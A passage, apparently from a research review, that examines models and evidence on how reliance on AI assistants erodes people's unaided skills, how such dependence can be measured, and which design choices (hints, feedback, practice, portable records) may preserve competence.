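The simulations also suggest that people keep more of their skill when the AI is less reliable. With an AI ability of 0.9 and no failures, average skill fell to 0.13. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, average skill fell only to 0.35, because people had to do the work themselves. Making people do 20% of their tasks without AI left them with 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rule. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people who started at 0.8 would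 still have lost more than half their skill. Required practice may be a good policy, but this model gives little reason to think that one day a week would be enough.

### How well the models fit real people

Huang and Vishnoi do not claim to have calibrated their model to people. A Δ of 2 makes the calculations easy to follow, but nobody has measured Δ for letter-writing or anything else. The safe limits of 33% and 11% illustrate how the boundary moves, but they can't be used to work out how many letters someone can safely delegate.

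Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in four fields, including school mathematics and colonoscopy, from a single result in each. For example, a 21% relative fall in adenoma detection over 12 weeks gives a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week. They acknowledge that some rate will always match a single number, so a straight line would have fitted just as well.

Some of the four results don't measure lost skill. In one, 38% of airline pilots failed a test of awareness, and Park and colleagues treated this as a 38% loss of skill in the average pilot. They also converted a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory into a decline of about 30%. The students in the mathematics study may have failed to learn something new rather than forgotten what they knew.

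Park and colleagues also cite that study as early support for their claim about recovery. They say students with a more restrictive AI tutor recovered fully, while those who delegated everything had persistent deficits. But the students took the exam only minutes after practising, so the study could not show whether any deficit persisted.

Their most ambitious test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. They fitted the skill equation to scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The equation accounted for 94.6% of the variation with three parameters, whereas the alternatives needed 16 or 30 to do slightly better. But the equation describes change, so it also needs a starting score for each country, and the count of three doesn't seem to include these.

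Even a perfect fit would provide little evidence about the feedback loop, because Park and colleagues tested only half the model. They took delegation from the internet figures instead of letting it respond to students' skill. Internet use also may not involve delegating mathematics, since a teenager with a phone may be watching videos. Many other things changed in schools over those years, and Park and colleagues accept that their analysis can't establish a cause.

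More recent results are mixed. Between 2015 and 2025, average mathematics scores fell by 22 points in OECD countries and by 8 among other participants, according to the OECD (2026). This fits the idea that countries with more internet use lost more skill. But the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* shows that science scores did not change between 2022 and 2025, while mathematics fell by 9 points and reading by 14. If technology were eroding students' abilities in general, science scores would probably have fallen too.

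Chatbots can't explain the longer decline either. The OECD average in mathematics fell by 17 points between 2018 and 2022, before most students had access to them. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, 46% of students in OECD countries were using chatbots at least weekly to help them learn by 2025. Students who used AI to draft their writing assignments did worse than those who didn't, but weaker students may also have more reason to ask for a draft.

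### When the AI is better than an expert

Park and colleagues estimated how close real systems are to the threshold by dividing AI scores on four tests by the scores of human experts. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57 and GPT-4 averaged 0.86, which would mean that AI passed the threshold in March 2023. That date is doubtful, because a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result reduces its average to 0.83. Later systems were clearly above the threshold, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025.

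At that level, people in the simulation lose nearly all their skill by the end of its 200 steps. Park and colleagues don't say how long a step is, which makes the prediction very hard to prove wrong. If a step is a week, almost 200 have passed since GPT-4 came out, and regular users should already show a huge loss of skill. If it is a month, the simulation covers nearly 17 years.

Park and colleagues cap AI's ability on this scale at 1, but AI now outperforms human experts on many tasks, which would put it above 1. Their equations then have only one stable outcome, in which everyone who delegates at all ends up delegating everything. Huang and Vishnoi's model gives the same result when the AI is perfect. Taken literally, both models imply that people will eventually lose every skill at which AI is clearly better.

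Calculators are a good reason to doubt this. They have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades, and mental arithmetic may have declined but hasn't disappeared. Park and colleagues reply that calculators replace only a tiny share of mental work, while AI replaces much more. The distinction is sensible, but neither of their equations includes the share of work a tool can do.

People also have reasons to do things that a machine does better. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet people still learn chess because they want to play it. One variation of Huang and Vishnoi's model adds a fixed penalty for delegating, and enjoyment of a task would work the same way. With a penalty of 0.25, people treat even a perfect AI as if its skill were only 0.5, and the boundary moves back up to a third. The danger is therefore greatest for work that people do only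 for the result, such as tax returns.

People may also use the time they save to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with a version of their model that has two skills. When the AI could do only one of them, people who spent their spare time on the other ended up slightly more capable overall, but they lost both skills when the AI could do both.

### Getting a skill back

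Both models allow people to recover if the AI disappears. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone who starts with a skill of 0.5 and delegates everything takes 5.1 units of time to fall to 0.1. Without the AI, they take 3.1 units to get back to 0.5. They are stuck only while the AI is available, because they keep choosing to use it. An employer could end the delegation overnight, but Heydari (2026) points out in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* that giving a task back to someone does not immediately restore the skill.

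Park and colleagues expect recovery to be far slower, writing that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI. In a supplement, they estimate that skill would take about 2,000 time steps to rise from 0 to 0.5, but solving their equation with the same settings gives about 92. Their estimate seems to be based on people continuing to learn at their slow initial rate, whereas in the equation they learn faster as their skill returns. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 78.

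The same equation undermines the claim about centuries. With the usual settings, 100 steps of total delegation reduce a skill of 0.8 to 0.04, and about 86 steps of practice restore it. Retraining would be long and unpleasant, but it would take no longer than the period of dependence.

Even this may be too pessimistic for individuals. Park and colleagues intend an ε of 0.01 for institutions that have lost a skill. They suggest 0.25 for individuals, because people retain traces of what they once knew. With that value, the recovery time falls from 78 steps to 28.

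They base this on research into forgetting and relearning, which goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. In the 1880s, he memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later relearned them. Relearning took about a third less time after a day and about a fifth less after a month. Psychologists call this difference "savings". In 1984, Harry Bahrick reported that people who had studied Spanish at school forgot a lot in the first few years, but then kept much of the rest for at least another 25 years without practice.

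Neither model accounts for savings, because each describes a person's skill with a single number. A widow who paid her own bills before she married and one who never paid any might both score zero on a test about bills. Under either model, both would take equally long to learn, but the research on savings suggests the first would learn faster.

Savings are less reassuring for some kinds of reliance. Remembering syllables and vocabulary is simpler than judging whether a letter makes a good argument, and a complex skill might not return as readily. A student who has used AI from the beginning may have nothing to relearn. An institution could also find it harder to recover than any of its members would, because if all the experienced staff have retired, nobody is left to teach the others.

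### Evidence that could settle it

Huang and Vishnoi explain how researchers could test for the feedback loop. Participants would do similar tasks for months with an AI available, and the researchers would record how many tasks they delegated. Participants would have to do some tasks, chosen at random, alone, because otherwise they might keep only the easy ones for themselves and seem more skilled than they were. The AI would also do the tasks by itself for comparison.

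The researchers could use these records to estimate Δ and κ and work out which side of the boundary each person was on. Huang and Vishnoi illustrate this with invented data for someone whose delegation rises from 20% to 38% while their skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. With an AI skill of 0.8, the safe limit for this person would be below 10%, so the model predicts they will become fully dependent.

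If the model is right, people near the boundary should become less alike over time, and delaying the AI for some of them should change their eventual outcomes. If people who start with equal skill do equally well later, regardless of how much they relied on the AI early on, the loop is probably unimportant.

Researchers could test recovery by taking the AI away from people whose skill had faded and teaching them alongside beginners with the same scores. If the former experts learned much faster, dependence would be easier to reverse than either model implies. If they learned no faster, and those with the least remaining skill barely improved, Park and colleagues would have their first direct evidence. The study would also need a comparison group that had never had the AI.

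The researchers could then give the AI back. In both models, people who had regained enough skill would keep doing most of the work themselves, while the others would become dependent again. A short break from AI might therefore make no lasting difference, even if everyone improved during it.

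## How should dependence be measured?

If someone performs worse after losing an AI assistant, that shows the assistant was useful, not that it did harm. People also read more slowly without their reading glasses, but this doesn't mean the glasses damaged their eyes. Measuring harm takes more than one test, because a user may have lost a skill, lost information, picked up the assistant's mistakes or stopped wanting to work alone.

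### The withdrawal gap and the lasting effect

The withdrawal gap compares a person with themselves. It is the difference between their performance with the assistant and without it, at the same point in time. The lasting effect is the difference in unaided performance between people with one history of AI use and comparable people with another history. In simple notation,

Withdrawal gap = A − U

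Lasting effect = U − C

Here A is how well someone does with the assistant, U is how well they do alone, and C is how well comparable people with a different history do alone. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give more general versions of both formulas.

The first formula captures what Jeffrey Anderson and Sam Zaza call "fluent dependence", in which work done with AI meets the required standard but the person has not developed the ability it seems to show. A student might hand in a well-argued essay, for example, without being able to build an argument alone. Anderson and Zaza propose giving people matching tasks with and without AI. A large gap in results would give a teacher reason not to treat the essay as evidence of the student's ability. But it would not show that AI had made the student worse, since the student may never have been able to argue well.

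Suppose that Maria and Tom have both used an assistant to write letters for two years, and that an examiner marks their letters out of 100. Before they had the assistant, Maria scored 50 and Tom scored 65. These are invented scores for the two of them now:

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| With the assistant (A) | 85 | 85 |
| Alone (U) | 50 | 50 |
| Similar people who never used one, alone (C) | 50 | 65 |
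| Withdrawal gap (A − U) | 35 | 35 |
| Lasting effect (U − C) | 0 | −15 |

Both would struggle equally if the assistant disappeared tomorrow, but only Tom has become worse than people like him who never had one.

Comparing each person with their own earlier score would have given the same answer, but only because the non-users' scores hadn't changed. If people like Maria who didn't use the assistant had improved from 50 to 58 by writing their own letters, Maria would still score 50 and seem unharmed compared with her earlier score. The lasting effect would be −8, because she missed that practice.

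The withdrawal gap also depends on how good the assistant is. If a new model raised both people's scores with AI to 95, both gaps would grow from 35 to 45, although neither person had changed. We should therefore expect withdrawal gaps to widen as models improve, even if nobody's skills fade.

Researchers can't measure an assistant's lasting effect on one person, because nobody can both use it for two years and go without it for the same two years. They can only compare group averages, which don't show whether a particular user who got worse would have done so without the assistant.

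People can have a withdrawal gap and still be better off for having used AI. ZNetwork's *the other thing work produces* describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, whose productivity rose by about 15% on average with an AI assistant. When the software occasionally failed, agents who had used it before lost part of their improvement but kept the rest, so they seem to have learned something from it.

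Even the score with AI can be hard to interpret, because an AI assistant can often do the whole task. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that examiners dealt with weaker tools by changing the questions. When they allowed books, they asked students to apply facts instead of looking them up, and when they allowed calculators, they sorted questions by how much a calculator would help. For AI, the paper recommends first checking that the assistant does not pass alone, and using the same version throughout. Without that check, the AI might have done all the work behind a high score. The withdrawal gap would then show only how much better the AI is than the person, not how well they work together.

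### Compared with whom, and after how long?

The size of a lasting effect can depend heavily on the comparison group and the delay before testing. In the experiment by Corbett and Tangen, an AI tried to talk people out of a false belief about psychology. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimated how much lower their belief was, on a scale from 0 to 100, than in two other groups:

| Comparison group | Immediately | After ten days | After two months |
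|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to an AI about something else | 37 | 30 | 21 |
| Read a textbook-style passage | 10 | 13 | 8 |

The measured benefit of the same conversation therefore ranged from 8 to 37 points, depending on the comparison. The first row shows whether the conversation had much effect, but a teacher choosing between the AI and a textbook needs the second.

People also drop out before the later tests. After two months, 92% of the textbook group were still taking part, but only 80% of those who had talked to the AI about something else. If the people who left held different beliefs from those who stayed, the comparison could be biased. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested this by assuming that the missing people in any one group believed the false claim up to 30 points more or less than expected. In every case, the advantage over the unrelated conversation still shrank over the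 two months.

A comparison group that has never used AI may soon be hard to find. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, cite a survey in which 95% of UK undergraduates used AI in some way in 2026. The few who don't are probably unusual in other ways. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the comparison group can use AI too. Researchers could compare people who get the AI's answer immediately with people who must try the task first. This comparison may also be more useful to someone deciding how to use AI.

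A study has to state what kind of AI help people had. GPT Base and GPT Tutor, for example, were both versions of GPT-4, so a finding that "AI users" did worse would be of little use to a school choosing between them.

Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that nobody lost anything, because a small study can easily miss a real loss. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues recommend setting the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then testing whether the true difference lies within that limit. Nobody had set such a limit for the exam that followed GPT Tutor, so they report only that they detected no difference.

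### Learning the AI's mistakes

A single score can also hide a change in how someone thinks. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells, and a majority of one particular colour indicated the disease.

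The students first classified 60 pictures. Half of the students, chosen at random, also saw advice from a simulated AI. It was right about 50 pictures but wrong about all ten in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. The researchers didn't show any of those ten until after the tenth picture, so that students wouldn't distrust the AI from the start. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right. Everyone then classified 25 new pictures without advice.

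The students who had seen the AI's advice kept making its mistake, and got 26% of the 40/60 pictures wrong, compared with 1% for the other students. They may also have kept some of its good guidance, since they got almost none of the remaining pictures that had a right answer wrong, compared with about 2% for the other students. But nearly everyone could do this part of the task anyway.

Five of the 20 pictures with a right answer were of the kind the AI had got wrong. On these figures, the group that had earlier received AI advice would score about 94% overall, and the group that had not would score about 98%. If only one picture in ten had been of that kind, the scores would be about 97% and 98%. An examiner who saw only those totals would probably see no problem, even though the group with earlier AI advice was misdiagnosing a quarter of the patients of that kind.

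The students may have learned a single rule that produced both the good habit and the bad one. If dark cells indicated the disease, for instance, a student might have learned that 40% dark cells was enough to diagnose it. That rule works for the clear cases but fails for the 40/60 ones. It would also explain why these students tended to answer in line with the AI's error on new pictures with equal numbers of each colour. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues add that the original significance tests treated every answer as independent, although each student gave many, so the tests overstate how certain the results are.

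Later experiments using almost the same task show how much the choice of comparison group matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that a general warning about AI errors made people less likely to adopt the AI's mistake. Their third experiment, with 243 people, included a group who read the warning and then worked without AI throughout. People who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than that group. If the study had compared only people who received the warning with people who didn't, the warning might have looked like a solution.

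### Asking people how dependent they are

Questionnaires are much cheaper than experiments, and researchers have written many of them. Researchers usually report a scale's reliability, which in these studies means how consistently people answer questions that are supposed to measure the same thing. Reliability normally runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 is often treated as acceptable. A reliable scale can still measure something other than dependence.

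*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these questionnaires and tests one, the LLM-D12. Hossain and Nawmi developed another, the Generative AI Reliance Types Scale.

| Scale | Questions | What it covers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11 | Preoccupation with AI, harm to social life, study or work, and discomfort when access is limited | Acceptable, according to Tran and colleagues |
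| LLM-D12, Spanish version | 12 | Dependence for tasks and decisions, and dependence for companionship | 0.89 overall, 0.86 and 0.85 for the two parts |
| Generative AI Reliance Types Scale | 20 | Four ways of relying on AI in academic writing | 0.75 to 0.88 for its parts |

People taking the LLM-D12 rate their agreement with statements such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" and "I share details about my private life with it". Tran and colleagues gave it to 386 people in Spain who used a language model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, so the study can't show how light users would score.

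The Reliance Types Scale measures how students use AI. *Strategic* users plan what they want from it and check the result. *Instrumental* users hand over surface jobs such as proofreading. *Dependent* users hand over most of the work, including the ideas. *Dialogic* users develop their ideas in conversation with it. Hossain and Nawmi tested the scale on 382 undergraduates and interviewed 14 students. They found that planning and checking were better treated as separate habits. This makes sense, since someone can plan carefully what to ask an AI and then believe whatever it replies.

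Some researchers distinguish reliance, which is something people do, from dependence, which is a harmful psychological pattern. A student may rely on AI to write every essay without feeling attached to it. Scales such as the AIDep-22, which covers emotional dependence and loss of control, measure dependence.

None of these scales seems to have been checked against the thing this chapter of research most needs to predict, which is unaided performance.

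Tran and colleagues compared LLM-D12 scores with scores on other questionnaires. People who scored higher on either part tended to report more internet addiction and more trust in their AI, but their scores had little or no relation to how much they enjoyed difficult thinking. Hossain and Nawmi relied on students' reports about their own writing.

People can also agree with the same statement for different reasons. Tom might agree that he feels less confident without the assistant because his letters have got worse. Maria might agree because she never wrote well. A third person might write as well as ever but know that the assistant writes better. All three would get the same number of points for agreeing.

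People's ratings of their own ability with AI poorly predict their test scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that had measured people's knowledge of AI with both self-ratings and tests, and found an average correlation of only 0.055, which could easily be zero. All three studies came from one research programme and measured knowledge of AI, not dependence on it. Still, anyone who wants to use a questionnaire in place of an unaided test should first show that the two agree.

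Several of the scales also borrow from the study of addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, follows psychiatric criteria for addiction, including preoccupation, loss of control and withdrawal. Tran and colleagues object that this approach puts different kinds of reliance on a single scale of severity. Someone who uses AI all day to work faster may get the same score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. Discomfort when access is limited is also a questionable sign of a problem, since people who need reading glasses are uncomfortable without them too.

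Some people do use AI compulsively, and Tran and colleagues accept that questions about addiction suit harmful overuse. They note that high scores on these scales go with lower wellbeing and disruption to study or social life. The LLM-D12 instead scores practical and social dependence separately and treats neither as a disorder in itself. This distinguishes people who rely on AI for work from those who rely on it for company, although one of its statements, about losing track of time spent using the AI, still resembles a question about addiction.

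### Chat logs and reluctance to work alone

Chat logs record what people do, and an employer could collect them for years without setting anyone a test. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) examined whether such logs can show who will be able to solve problems without the assistant. They had 250 people solve a board-game puzzle (Connect Four or Othello) with an AI assistant, and then one or two similar puzzles without it. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time, so differences in its help came mostly from how people talked to it, not from whether it knew the answer.

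People who explained their own thinking to the assistant tended to do better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and people who asked directly for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). People also did better after the assistant had explained the position on the board and worse after it had only given them the next move.

These correlations are too weak to judge any one person by. They also don't show that thinking aloud helps, since people who understand a game better have more thoughts to explain. Li and colleagues excluded skilled players and recorded everyone's first move before the assistant became available, but one move is a crude measure of ability. Participants attempted the unaided puzzles in the same session, so the study can't show whether logs predict performance months later.

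The amount of use is even harder to interpret. If a man's requests for help with letters fall from twenty a month to five, he may have learned to write letters himself, switched to another assistant or written fewer letters.

Willingness to work without AI matters because people who are able to do a task still won't get it done if they don't try. Liu and colleagues measured willingness by counting skipped problems. Researchers could also ask how much extra pay people would want to do a task without AI. But reluctance doesn't necessarily mean dependence, since it is often sensible to prefer a tool that does the job better.

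To separate ability from effort, researchers could pay some participants for each correct answer and others a flat fee. If people who had used AI caught up with the comparison group only when paid per correct answer, they had probably kept the skill but lost the inclination to use it.

### A practical set of tests

Tests of dependence need to cover only the skills worth keeping. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest aiming for "governable dependence", which people can observe, which suits their role and which leaves them the abilities they still need. A doctor responsible for noticing an AI's mistakes has to be able to read a scan, but someone who uses an assistant to write rhymes for birthday cards probably doesn't need to keep that skill. People can't determine by measurement which abilities are worth keeping, but once they have decided, the following tests would cover most of what they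 could lose.

| Test | What it detects | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided tasks every few months, with a comparison group | A skill that has faded or never developed | Only in part; the full version is a proposal |
| Unaided tasks of the kind the assistant gets wrong | Mistakes learned from the assistant | Yes, in short experiments |
| Unaided tasks with payment by results | Unwillingness to try | Proposal |
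| Swapping the assistant for another | Loss of the personal store | Proposal |
| Asking users what the assistant holds and what they know | An inaccurate directory | With couples; for assistants, a proposal |
| Timing recovery after the assistant goes | How long a loss lasts | Proposal |

For the first test, the unaided tasks can sometimes come from ordinary work. The colonoscopy study compared 795 procedures done without AI before clinics introduced it with 648 done without AI afterwards, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026). The doctors did not have to sit an exam, but the study lacked a comparison group. Special tests give people practice, so the comparison group should take the same ones, and everyone should get new questions each time.

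Swapping assistants would separate the value of an assistant's general ability from the value of its personal store. Suppose the tenant with the leaking roof has to answer 20 questions about her dispute with the landlord. She answers seven alone, 11 with the same assistant when its memory is off, and 18 when its memory is back on. General ability then adds four answers, and the personal store adds seven. She should do the three rounds in that order, so that the stored answers don't help her in the earlier ones.

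Giving her another company's assistant instead would be a more realistic test of what happens after a ban or a closed account. Her score would then also depend on how good the new assistant was and how well she could use it, so she should have about a week to get used to it first.

Researchers could test the tenant's directory by asking her, before she looks anything up, whether she knows each fact herself and whether the assistant has it. They would then check both answers. Wegner and colleagues asked dating couples a similar question. The researchers should take some of the facts from the assistant's stored notes, because a list the tenant wrote herself would leave out whatever she had forgotten. The most useful discovery would be a fact that only the assistant holds and that she doesn't know it holds, such as the landlord's promise to repair the roof. She could then copy it somewhere safe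 while the assistant was still available.

The time people take to recover would show how serious a loss is. Researchers would take the assistant away, let people practise, and record how long they took to match the comparison group. If they recorded only the return to earlier scores, they would miss any progress the comparison group had made in the meantime. They would need to time the recovery of lost information separately, since practice can't bring back a deleted note. For an employer, the importance of recovery time depends mainly on how long the work can wait. Three weeks of relearning may be acceptable for a team that writes the annual report, but not for a payroll team if wages are due on Friday.

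## Which design choices keep people competent on their own?

Suppose a payroll team has used an assistant for so long that nobody on the team could run the payroll without it. Without banning the assistant, the employer could change how it helps, have the team practise without it, keep copies of what it stores, or arrange for some warning before it becomes unavailable. Each option has a drawback, usually the time it takes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

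### Hints before answers

People who try a problem before asking for help have to use what they already know, and they find out where they get stuck. If they then get a hint instead of the answer, they still solve part of the problem themselves.

In earlier experiments, hints seemed to do no harm but had no clear benefit. Students who had GPT Tutor later did about as well alone as people who had never had AI, and so did people who chose to ask GPT-5 for hints in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

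Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether a chatbot could teach 67 people in the US and UK to recognise fake news. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged whether four pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged four new items alone.

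Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But on the new items that people judged alone at the end of each session, accuracy was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first. Accuracy at the start of a session, before that day's discussion, fell by about 7 points, which could be due to chance. The start-of-session result is the better guide to lasting ability, because people had been away from the chatbot for two weeks. By the end of a session, they may have been tired or still expecting the chatbot to correct them. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so people may have done worse because they lost interest over the month.

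The researchers concluded that AI should coach people instead of giving them answers. They used a language model to label what the chatbot did in each conversation, then compared the labels with people's accuracy on fake items. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) but better alone afterwards (0.29). But when it asked people about their confidence, they tended to do worse alone (−0.42).

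This is weak evidence for coaching, because everybody had the same chatbot and nobody was randomly assigned to get questions. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people who were wrong and reassure people who were right, so someone good at spotting fakes would have needed less correction. Guiding questions correlated most strongly with accuracy before the conversations (0.46). Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that questions helped people learn over the four weeks, but the chatbot may have asked more questions when people were already good at the task. The 0.29 correlation is also barely statistically significant, and the researchers looked at about twenty strategies.

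Coaching also takes longer. In MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Danry calls it "very much a trade-off between speed and effort". Coaching may be less pleasant too. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) compared an AI that tutored high-school students with one that collaborated with them and one that solved problems for them. Students worked most actively with the tutor but also showed the most behavioural signs of stress.

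A more serious objection is that asking people to try first is hardest on those who know least. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) describes a study of 602 students in which strong students used an AI tutor selectively, while weak students tended to ask it before trying the problem. A rule that makes weak students try first may not help them, because some may not know enough to attempt the problem. In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper reported that beginners learned algebra faster by studying worked examples than by solving similar problems themselves. An assistant could therefore show a beginner a full solution to one problem, give hints on the next, and let the student solve the third alone.

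### Telling people when the AI was wrong

In an experiment by Vicente and colleagues, medical students who adopted an AI's mistakes never found out whether their answers were right. Feedback on both the student's answer and the AI's should make such errors easier to spot.

Cabitza and Vicente (2026) tested feedback of this kind in an experiment with 289 medical students, 221 of whom had help from an AI. The students made simulated diagnoses. Some cases followed rules they knew, and others depended on a hidden rule. One group saw the AI's advice, another also saw how confident the AI was, and a third saw the advice and then learned whether they and the AI had been right. Later, all of them diagnosed 70 cases alone. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the results:

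| Correct diagnoses without AI | Advice only | Advice and confidence | Advice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule (30 cases) | 48.0% | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| Known rules (40 cases) | 78.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| All 70 cases | 65.3% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

Every hidden-rule case was positive, so the feedback may only have made students more likely to say "positive". A doctor who says "positive" more often finds more disease but also sends more healthy people for tests. Adding hidden-rule cases with a negative answer would have shown whether the students had learned the rule.

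The researchers also assigned students to groups by month of birth. That is probably close enough to random, but the feedback group had only 57 students, compared with 94 in the group that saw the AI's confidence. The experiment provides some evidence that feedback changes what people do later, but much weaker evidence that it makes them better at diagnosis.

Feedback takes little effort from users, who only have to read it, but most work has no correct answer to check against. A tenant who sends her landlord a letter written by an assistant will never know whether her own draft would have worked better. When the outcome does become known, it is often late, as when a biopsy settles what a scan showed weeks before. Software could save both the doctor's opinion and the AI's and show them again when the biopsy result comes in. For the tenant's letter, a second opinion may be the best available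 substitute for a known outcome.

### Learning modes and who uses them

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all added modes to their assistants that guide people through a problem instead of answering at once. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's study mode asks questions and gives hints, while Google's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks whether the user understands them.

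These modes were fairly crude at first. *TeachLM* (2025) reports an informal test of all three on subjects from quadratic equations to Latin. None spent much time finding out what the learner already knew, and ChatGPT still gave answers away with little prompting. Newer models may well do better.

OpenAI tested study mode in a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used ordinary online resources, according to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes that there was no such gain in neuroscience. The comparison group had no AI, so the trial can't show whether students who have both study mode and ordinary ChatGPT would learn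 more with study mode.

OpenAI has since developed its own system for measuring learning over longer periods. The Durham article expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. However, the microeconomics result doesn't depend on the new measure, and the research lacks a longer test. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* says that the company worked with the University of Tartu and a Stanford group, and that a randomised trial is under way. The suspicion would be easier to answer if people outside the company could run the tests and publish whatever they found.

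It is hard to tell how many people use these modes. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) says that people have up to 70 million conversations a week with ChatGPT in which they test what they know, and that US messages about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week. Conversations worldwide can't be compared with messages in the US, and neither figure measures how many people turned study mode on.

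Experience with a university's own assistant suggests that people mostly use the features they are shown. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes software with a homework mode, which avoided giving direct answers, and a separate practice mode. If a student asked a homework question outside homework mode, the software prompted them to switch to it. Homework mode accounted for 54% of conversations. Students had to find practice mode for themselves, and they used it less.

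Deadlines also matter. In the small field study in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), students used an AI tutor in bursts while doing homework, and some stopped using it when it was slow. A teacher may have more influence than a software setting. *AI is changing how students learn* (Medzerian, 2025) reports a University of Southern California study in which most students used AI as a shortcut unless their professors guided them towards more thoughtful use.

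### Practice without the assistant

Airlines have considered planned practice for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying but pilots still have to take over when the autopilot fails. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

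Hand-flying skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a pilot can fly acceptably and still be less precise than before.

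US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration also advised airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when their workload is low. Its European counterpart gave similar advice that year. Quiet moments suit this practice because a pilot who is steering has less attention for everything else.

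But autopilots can also fail in difficult conditions. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Flying by hand in clear weather is poor preparation for that, so airlines also train pilots for emergencies in simulators, where mistakes are harmless.

A payroll team could do something similar. They may need to practise noticing errors more than calculating wages by hand, so their manager could give them a copy of an old payroll with a few planted errors to find and correct without the assistant. At home, the closest equivalent might be to write one letter a month alone, then ask the assistant what it would change.

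People can sometimes practice with the assistant on. In the simulator study, pilots who thought about unrelated things while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Staying involved may have kept those skills fresh, or better pilots may daydream less. If involvement helps, payroll staff could spend a few seconds estimating the total before the assistant calculates it.

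Nobody knows how much practice is enough. The model by Park and colleagues predicted that people who did 20% of their tasks alone would lose more than half their skill. Judging by the pilots who rarely practised but could still fly, this prediction seems too pessimistic, at least for skills people once learned thoroughly. It may not be too pessimistic for someone who has used an assistant since their first week in the job.

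### Records that people can take with them

Practice protects skills, but users can keep what an assistant has stored about them only if they have a copy they can read, correct and use elsewhere. They need to read it because assistants save things without being asked, and to correct it because wrong or outdated notes will otherwise carry over to the next assistant.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users view and delete saved facts and download old conversations. Anthropic and Google have also made it easier to import memories from a competitor. The user copies a ready-made request into the old assistant, asking it to list what it knows about them, and pastes the reply into the new one. This works without the competitor's cooperation, which matters because companies have less reason to help people leave than to help them join.

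A list like this is only a summary. For the tenant with the leaking roof, it might mention the dispute about repairs but omit her landlord's promise. The downloaded conversations would include the promise, but she would have to know to search for it. She can make either copy only while her account still works.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to receive, in machine-readable form, personal data they have provided to a company, and to pass it to another. The right applies when the company processes the data by automated means, on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators interpret "provided" to include what a service observes about someone, but not what it infers. The tenant's messages should therefore qualify. The assistant's note inferring that she dislikes confrontation probably wouldn't, although she could ask to see it under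 a separate right of access.

Using this right takes longer than clicking a download button. A company normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complicated. That might be soon enough for a tenant who wants her records for a court case, but not for one who is meeting her landlord on Friday. The law also doesn't require the new assistant to make good use of the records it receives.

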